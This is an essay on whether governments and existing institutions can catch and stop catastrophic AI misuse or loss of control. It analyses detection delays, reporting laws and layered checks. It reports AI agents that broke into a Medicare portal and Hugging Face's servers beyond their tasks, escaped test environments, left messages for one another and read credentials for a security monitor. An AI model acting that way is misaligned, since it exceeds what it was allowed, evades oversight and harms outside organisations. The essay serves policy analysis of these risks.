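# Whether Governments and Communication Between States Can Prevent Catastrophic Misuse of AI

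## The claim that existing institutions are enough

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI by a person, a group or a government in a way that causes mass death or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. Writers on AI policy usually discuss it alongside loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built and run it, and they cannot promptly stop it. States already have many institutions that bear on both dangers: regulators, public-health and intelligence agencies, police, armed forces with rules about who may give which orders, and ways of reaching other governments in a crisis.

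Some writers hold that these institutions are enough, given more money and some reform. Others argue that they are too slow, that the most important institutions do not exist yet, or that the people who run them may themselves misuse AI. If existing institutions are enough, governments should mostly fund them and leave AI companies free to release what they build. Otherwise, there is a stronger case for limiting what companies may build or publish.

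### Three threats

A check is any person, rule, device or institution that can stop a harmful act before it becomes irreversible. Which checks matter depends on who or what is doing the harm, and there are three different possibilities.

Misuse by private actors is the most familiar of them. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites the attack in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), partly because even this cult lacked the skills to make a contagious weapon. He argues that killing on a vast scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both, because somebody able to make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. An AI system that guided an average person through weeks or months of laboratory work would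 give the ability to people who have the motive. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, though this is a company's estimate of its own product. Amodei takes seriously the objection that disturbed loners may lack the patience for such a project or not want a weapon that could infect them, but he calls this "very flimsy protection".

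Misuse by those who govern looks different because the state is the attacker. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, notes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that autocratic governments already use AI, along with internet monitoring and face recognition, to control dissent. Suppose that a head of government used such a system to find and detain every organiser of the opposition before an election, and had software do the work of the clerks and police officers who might have refused. That society would lose the ability to remove its rulers and might not get it back.

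Loss of control could cause harm that nobody intended. An AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) doing routine work for an ordinary firm might copy itself to machines outside the firm's reach and keep working. There would be no culprit to deter or arrest, and no criminal order for an officer to refuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, raise this scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), mainly to say that they consider it speculative. They call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, as with an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have not finished measuring. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation would not tell anyone whether it will happen.

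The three dangers can overlap. A government rushing to automate its army might lose control of what it deployed. But a check that works against one may not work against the others. Police can stop a cult by arresting its members, but arrests do nothing to stop a runaway program, and police would be reluctant to arrest the person who commands them.

### Five premises, and who holds them

Hardly anyone states the optimistic claim whole. Assembled from the parts that different people defend, it looks like this:

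1. Governments learn of the danger in time.
2. They have the legal power and the practical means to stop it.
3. People in the chain of command, the line of authority through which military orders pass, refuse catastrophic orders and catch the errors of machines.
4. Rival states can warn one another and believe the warnings.
5. The record of nuclear weapons shows that such checks work.

The nuclear record is evidence for the other items on the list, not a separate step. Not every step is needed to stop every threat, since stopping a lone terrorist doesn't depend on a soldier disobeying orders.

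Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case that existing institutions would notice problems with AI and stop them. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats AI as a technology that will spread gradually through the economy and that society can govern much as it governs others. They argue that loss of control is unlikely because organisations do not hand important decisions to systems they have not tried out. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it near anything important. They add that existing controls on consequential decisions, from financial controls to safety rules, "create multiple layers of protection". They regard deception by an AI system as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

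*AI as Normal Technology* argues that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training the system to refuse cannot prevent all misuse. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop much of what remains. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are control over materials and the screening of orders. In a set of slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan says of society's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

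Narayanan and Kapoor's best worked example is the self-driving car. Waymo built a cautious safety culture and leads the field in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. Light regulation was enough because regulators could always threaten to revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause market success here, and they may well be right. But a car crash is local and visible, and investigators can usually trace it to the car, so regulators could see the results of their mistakes and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that regulators have been slow with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. A germ of unknown origin may be just as hard to trace, and a society might not get the chance to correct its mistakes afterwards.

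The same difficulty affects the history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders caught up by paying people to report flaws, patching software faster, and running attackers' automated tools on their own systems first. Their record is good, but it only covers harms from which recovery was possible.

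The claim also depends on what "existing" means. Narayanan and Kapoor want biological threats stopped where people buy materials and order genes. Amodei finds that stage poorly protected. When he wrote, in January 2026, no US federal rule required gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders, and in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 36 of 38 providers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for better screening. They concede in the 2026 essay that "we are not great at normal policymaking", and that Congress and the agencies have done little so far on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. So they are arguing that institutions of a familiar kind would be enough if somebody built and funded them, which is a weaker but more plausible claim than that the present ones are enough.

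Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, comes closer to the strong version of the claim. In RealClearWorld in February 2026, he wrote of international coordination, "We don't need new institutions; we need to fund and empower existing ones." Within the United States, he wants each agency to regulate AI in its own sector, so the Department of Transportation would oversee autonomous vehicles and the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee algorithmic trading. He compares this with aviation, where regulators oversee aircraft without having to build them. He would also require testing before the federal government buys a high-risk system. These proposals seem sensible for cars and trading, but he gives no agency the job of stopping an AI-assisted plague or a president who misuses AI. He also rules out loss of control by assuming that AI "has no agency" and does not spontaneously develop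 goals.

Buccino is also the one who leans on the nuclear record. After 1945 the world faced a technology that could end civilisation, and it responded with civilian oversight under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, then with safety standards from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and with treaties that limited the spread of the weapons. He does not say that this removed the risk, only that it managed it, and he thinks AI far easier to manage. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share his taste for ordinary regulation, part company with him here. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get and possible to watch, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and, in their judgement, a rival state can match the best systems within months. Even with the uranium, they add, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. (What the absence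 of nuclear war proves about the checks on those weapons is a further dispute.)

Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, defends the premise about the chain of command in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He is responding to a study from King's College London in which language models, playing out international crises, turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Singer argues that no government will let a model make that decision. An enemy could manipulate the data that the system sees, and nobody has data from nuclear wars to train it on. He also cites legal barriers, such as a 2025 US defence act that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. But he admits that laws can change, and he relies mainly on the character of politicians, who he says will not give away "the most important decision of their lives". He thinks autocrats are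 even less likely to do so, and reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI in nuclear decisions.

This is a persuasive argument that leaders won't delegate the decision to AI, but it offers much less reassurance about a leader who keeps the decision and makes it badly or criminally. Singer says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise the launch of China's nuclear weapons, so the trait that keeps AI out of the decision also keeps colleagues out of it. He does not say whether the officers below such a leader would refuse the order. His essay is fairly gloomy overall, because he expects AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misjudgement and weapons that leave less time to think.

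The claim that rival states can warn and believe each other has the fewest outright defenders. Amodei describes himself as generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for biological weapons because, he argues, dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. Bengio thinks treaties are worth pursuing if states see a common interest and can verify compliance, but verification is difficult for software, which is easy to alter and hide. Singer adds that a general can count a rival's ships and missiles but has no comparable way to measure its AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed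 to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

Bengio denies the claim most directly. He writes that even if engineers knew how to control an AI far more capable than people, the political institutions to keep humans from abusing it on a catastrophic scale "would still be missing". He means abuse by companies that capture their own governments and by governments that oppress their people or dominate other countries. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows when they will be needed. He also doubts that companies will behave well voluntarily, and cites thalidomide and fossil fuels as cases where profit conflicted with the public interest. Amodei is less definite. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) highlights a passage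 in which he finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems have the maturity for the power that is coming.

Part of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio thinks that with stakes this high, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% probability on AI causing extinction-level harm. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such figures unsupported personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count and the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They put the burden on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. More data on AI will not by itself settle who bears the burden, because that is partly a dispute about liberty.

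Their essay, the most developed version of the optimistic case, also offers little on how to prevent misuse by those who govern. It expressly leaves out military AI. They list mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the dangers they take most seriously, but their remedy is to spread power and resources more widely, which existing institutions do not do on their own.

### What it would take for the checks to suffice

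The claim that existing institutions are enough is stronger than the claim that they help. Nobody in this debate thinks that regulators or loyal officers are useless, and Bengio would count any fall in the probability of catastrophe as a win. To be enough, the existing checks must stop the harm before it becomes irreversible, and keep doing so for as long as people keep trying to cause it and systems keep failing, with a remaining risk low enough to accept.

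The requirement about time fits on one line:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Institutions can all do their jobs and still respond too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered germ spreads past the point of containment 14 days after its release. Laboratories take nine days to recognise it, ministers take two to agree on a response, and health workers take five to carry it out. The response fails because it is complete only on day 16. If the laboratories had recognised the germ three days sooner, the same response would have succeeded with a day to spare. Amodei expects responses to real outbreaks to come too late to prevent much of the damage, because a germ spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment have to be organised across huge numbers of people.

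The time available to act varies enormously from one danger to another. Leaders under nuclear attack have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify the warning and weigh a reply. Singer says that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles cut this to single digits because sensors detect them later. A twelve-minute procedure that used to be fast enough would then be too slow, even if everyone involved were just as competent. Open-weight models are a different extreme case. The developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, a check on access to it can only have worked before publication. Later checks, such as screening gene orders, might still prevent harm.

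Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators can see trouble coming because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that regulation would be harder if adoption were very fast, but say they had not seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks. This is a reasonable defence against accidents in hospitals or banks, but not against deliberate attacks. They acknowledge this in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. They also put the gap between the best AI systems and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If that is right, restricting the best systems gives slower institutions only a few months, and whether that helps depends on what they do in that time.

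The other requirement is numerical, and intuitions about it tend to be wrong. Layered checks have wide support in this debate. Bengio asks for "defense in depth", and Narayanan and Kapoor use the same phrase. If one check misses the danger, another is supposed to catch it. Suppose there are four checks and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, so four mediocre checks seem to make an excellent system.

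This result holds only if the four checks fail independently. Suppose that in 2% of cases a shared cause defeats all four at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The total is then about 2.01%, with the extra 0.01% coming from cases where the four happen to fail separately. That is about two hundred times worse, even though each check works exactly as before in the other 98% of cases.

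Repeated attempts raise the risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt gets through. Over 50 attempts, this is about 0.5% with four independent checks and about 64% with the shared cause of failure. A catastrophe becomes as likely as not after some 6,900 attempts if the checks are independent, but after 35 with the shared cause.

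| Assumption | Chance that one attempt gets through | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Four checks, and a shared cause defeats all of them in 2% of cases | 2.01% | 64% |
| The same, with a fifth check that has the same weakness | 2.00% | 64% |
| Four checks, and a shared cause defeats all of them in 1% of cases | 1.01% | 40% |
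| Four checks with no single shared cause, but once the first fails each later one fails half the time | 1.25% | 47% |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real check. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about baseless probabilities would apply to anyone who treated them as a forecast. The calculation also treats every attempt as alike, but in practice defenders and plotters both learn from foiled plots, and plotters may wait for a week when the checks are weak. The comparison between the rows is still useful. A fifth check that shares the weakness of the other four adds almost no protection, while halving the shared weakness lowers the 50-attempt figure from 64% to 40%. The last row is perhaps the most realistic, since checks that are only somewhat alike, with staff who have the same training and read the same reports, can still lose most of the benefit of having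 four checks.

The number of attempts depends on the threat. For private actors it could be large, which is the point of Amodei's remark that the motive for mass killing, however rare, "only has to materialize once". He is adding up small chances over millions of people and several years, and does not expect an attack on the day it becomes possible.

For loss of control, the most likely shared cause of several checks failing at once is the AI system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all, just as worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They use this to argue against confining powerful AI to a few companies, but it applies equally to the checks on AI. If the agency that watches for trouble, the company that investigates it and the official who decides what to do all rely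 on the same model, they may all miss the same problem.

A head of government who misuses AI can cause several checks to fail at once. He may appoint the people who run the agency that would notice, command the forces that would intervene, and decide whether to tell other states anything. Suppose he can disable three of four checks. If the remaining one fails one time in ten, he has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The useful checks against this threat are the ones he cannot dismiss or command, such as a court he did not appoint or an officer who will not obey. The total number of institutions in a country is a poor guide to how many such checks it has.

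Late detection can also cause several checks to fail at once. Every check that responds to an alarm starts only when somebody raises it, so a delay leaves less time for all of them. Even a regulator with ample powers, or a government with a perfectly working line to a rival capital, can do nothing about a danger nobody has reported to them.

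## How soon governments learn of a dangerous AI event

When an AI system does something dangerous, the people best placed to notice usually work for the company that runs it. They have to spot the event, work out that their own system caused it, and tell a government agency. The agency then has to tell somebody who can order a response. The time to detect in the inequality above is the total time these steps take. Several incidents in 2026 are documented with enough dates to measure some of the steps. The best-documented were small losses of control, in which an AI agent broke into somebody else's computers while doing a task its developer had set.

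### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages, which a minister gave parliament in November.

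OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the intrusion. The team found it while looking back through billions of agent runs, in a review that OpenAI began after a much worse incident in July. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. That makes 83 days from intrusion to notice. (The usual figure is 84, as in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports. It sets the American date of the intrusion, 18 June, against the Australian date of the email.)

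OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later said, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, that it had wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed report, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During the 29 days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles says Altman did not mention the incident.

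OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline, all within a day. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the intrusion.

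The email reported that a government server had a vulnerability and that an AI system had found and exploited it without anyone asking it to. Services Australia handled the vulnerability respectably but did not address the AI system's behavior. It rated the incident's impact "low" and wrote in a briefing for its minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. Nobody at the agency had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year. A ministerial staffer raised the omission on 19 September, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

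OpenAI had made a similar mistake in July. It first treated the attack on another company, described below, mainly as a security issue. It later decided that the cause was models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Misaligned here means that the models behaved in ways their developer did not want. When an AI system ignores its limits, the news ought to go to people who can ask what else it has done, but if the event is labelled a software flaw, the news goes to the people who patch servers.

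The documents also show that the government had its own reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September a staffer worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The government announced the breach itself six days later, and was far less secretive than the Soviet government was about Chernobyl. But a report may embarrass the agency that receives it, which is a reason to require that reports go to more than one place.

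A more alarming message might have moved faster through the same offices. The invented germ described earlier spreads beyond containment in 14 days, so if a warning about it took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the head of government, five days would be left for everything else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The worse incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another on an improvised board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about the same board, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes both dates from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company concedes that some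 early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and on 16 July announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack. By 19 July it had connected a break-in on its own network with its tests of hacking ability, and it began cancelling stolen passwords and keys. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some more. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

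Reuters' sources give a slightly different account in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, placing the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI says that the Reuters report contains "several inaccuracies" but did not describe them when asked. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew of the attack first and told the public, and OpenAI discovered its own part in it several days later. OpenAI often runs several tests at once, and people familiar with its practices told Reuters that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

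OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and said that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. So OpenAI was able to report before finishing its investigation. That attack was serious, and the victim had already made it public. OpenAI waited 29 days to report a minor breach that nobody outside the company knew about. Two cases are too few to tell how much severity and publicity each affected the timing, but in both, OpenAI decided when to tell the government.

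Other developers also disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that went back to April. In September Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model. The table gives only the first and last dates for these two cases.

| Incident | System acted | Developer knew its own system was responsible | A government heard | Public heard | From the act to public disclosure of the developer's role |
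|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September by email; prime minister's office on 19 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By about 20 July, from the victim | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 10 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Gemini (Google) | May | – | – | September | 3 to 5 months |

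The ten-day case is the one in which a competent victim raised the alarm. It also prompted OpenAI to review its records, which brought the Medicare breach to light. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties as a result of that review. MeriTalk cites press reports that the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. Anthropic and Meta also made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, though it does not prove, that companies look harder for such events after one has made the news.

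### What the law requires

A legal duty to report could have shortened the 29 days in the middle of the Medicare case. It could have done much less about the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. If OpenAI had faced a three-day deadline and nothing else had changed, the prime minister's office would have heard after 66 days instead of 92.

The effect of a reporting duty depends on which events must be reported and when the deadline starts to run. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

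Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents in California:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The statute reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
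- A model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

The Medicare breach fits none of these, because it injured nobody and the agent bypassed a website's controls, not OpenAI's. The Hugging Face attack might fit the last, because the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment during a test meant to measure hacking, not escape. But OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. Even if the law applied, a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI made the attack public.

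The result changes if the alert of 27 June counts as the moment OpenAI "discovered" the incident. A 15-day deadline would then have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and a 72-hour deadline on 30 June, before the attack began. But the staff who saw the alert did not think it worth stopping a test, so they very probably would not have reported it to the state. To get that warning to a government in time, a law would have to cover near misses, in which a system gets past its limits but does no harm. California's last category comes closest, but it requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which leaves a developer wide discretion to decide that nothing reportable has happened.

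New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a stricter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and that period can start once they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company could not then wait for its investigation to finish before reporting, as OpenAI did in August. But the amended Act follows California's definitions closely, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach either.

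The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days if the model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline was 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. A breach that Australia called minor might not count as serious.

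| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Largest penalty | When the Medicare report would have been due, if the rule had covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation | 27 August |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 15 August |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 17 August |

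These dates are counted from 12 August, when OpenAI certainly had the incident on record, and they fall two to four weeks before OpenAI's email. They would have helped California, New York or Brussels, but they would have helped Canberra only if one of those three had passed the news on.

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks for which officials must prepare. Such a plan covers how officials respond once they know of an incident, but does not by itself require developers to report one. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the American or European rules. However, the duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, so a Chinese company in Hugging Face's position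 would have had to report, but one in OpenAI's position probably would not.

Australia had no AI reporting duty in 2026 but now intends to create one. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a new regulator, independent checks of frontier models and compulsory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The promise goes further than the official recommendation behind it, which was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). But the recommended reporting would extend to "misaligned behaviour", with no mention of death or injury. A duty with that trigger would have covered the Medicare breach and perhaps the warnings of May and June.

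The government has not decided the reporting deadline. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian press coverage. This protection is sensible because a company that expects punishment for whatever it reveals has a reason not to look very hard for problems. Agents often misbehave in small ways, so a broad reporting trigger could bring an agency thousands of trivial notices, and it may overlook the serious one, much as OpenAI's own staff let the June alert pass.

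### What a reporting duty cannot reach

All of these rules except China's cybersecurity ones rely on a developer to report on itself. This is hard to avoid because the developer has the logs, but it also lets the developer decide what outsiders examine. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack, but only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the warnings of May and June, the week in which the company worked out that it was responsible, and 19 July, when, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke into more of the company's own systems. OpenAI described those events in its own report, but the two organisations did not check that account.

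The agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's network, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A system with access to the monitor may be able to cause an incident and also prevent its detection, a common-cause failure that would leave the developer with nothing to report. Letting other people report dangers is a partial remedy. SB 53 protects certain employees who do so and requires the state to accept reports from the public.

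Models that a company uses only internally are hard for outsiders to see. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Medicare agent was internal too. California's rules cover internal models most fully. Their definition of an incident does not depend on release, and the largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the prototype at all.

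The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to notice misuse, because someone who runs the model on private hardware leaves no record with the company. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for forensic work during the attack, after proprietary AI systems refused to help because their safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker. The developer would also have no record of a group using such a model to plan a biological attack. No reporting law would give the police advance notice of that group, and California's rule on catastrophic harm would apply only after the harm had happened. Governments would have to rely on other sources, such as informants, suppliers of genetic material or hospitals that see unusual cases.

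Secret government projects also fall outside reporting rules. The EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national-security uses, and California's law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Even without these exemptions, reports of a president's misuse would go to officials who work for him. Legislators, courts, journalists and foreign governments would most likely have to learn of it from an insider willing to talk.

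### Whether the delays mattered

None of the incidents is known to have done great harm, which is a serious point in favour of existing institutions. Hugging Face ended the attack within days, without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI then searched its own records, found more incidents and told the organisations concerned. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and Australia completed a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations within seven weeks of announcing the Medicare breach. Marles called the impact of that breach "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the evidence supports him. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a society to become resilient in this way, as small failures come to light and defenders and lawmakers adjust.

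The harm was small mainly because of what the agents were trying to get, which was the answers to a test in one case and some figures on health spending in the other. A faster or slower warning would have made little difference to that harm. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. If they had been trying to do damage there, or if a person with that aim had been directing them, OpenAI would still not have understood what was happening until 20 July.

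Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, also said that the time between the detection of a software vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. No method was given for the estimate. If ten hours is roughly right, OpenAI's email sat unopened for more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed to exploit a detected vulnerability.

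Nobody knows how many similar events remain undiscovered. The public knows about the Medicare breach because Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents in July, which prompted OpenAI to look for other incidents. Services Australia did not detect the break-in to its own portal and only learned of it twelve weeks later from OpenAI, whose agent was responsible.

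## What governments can do to stop a dangerous AI system

A government that learns of a dangerous AI system in time still needs a law that lets it intervene, a practical way to stop the system, and leaders willing to use both. It may have some of these without the others. For example, engineers may be able to switch a system off in minutes when it is unclear who can legally order them to, or a minister may have broad legal powers but no practical way to stop a program running in another country. In June 2026 the United States government had all three for one kind of intervention, and it acted very quickly.

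### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model with safeguards for general use, and was offering the same model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a smaller group. At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening, Anthropic announced that it was cutting off every customer, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes these events and disputes the reason for the order.

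The Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers. These controls usually keep goods and technical knowledge from leaving the country, but US law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

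The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. By Anthropic's account, officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. The company says that the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down, so its account does not settle whether officials were right to worry. But if the account is accurate, an attacker could have found the same vulnerabilities by switching to another company's model.

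About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The article also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

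Anthropic acted within hours of receiving the letter. That is impressively fast for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it counts against the view that governments are always too slow. It was possible because Anthropic obeyed and because, as far as anyone knows, every copy of the model was on machines that Anthropic controlled or rented.

The directive restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them, and the company's American staff could have kept using them internally. If the danger had been a model acting against its developer's wishes on the developer's own network, a ban on foreign users would have done very little to reduce it.

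### What American law allows

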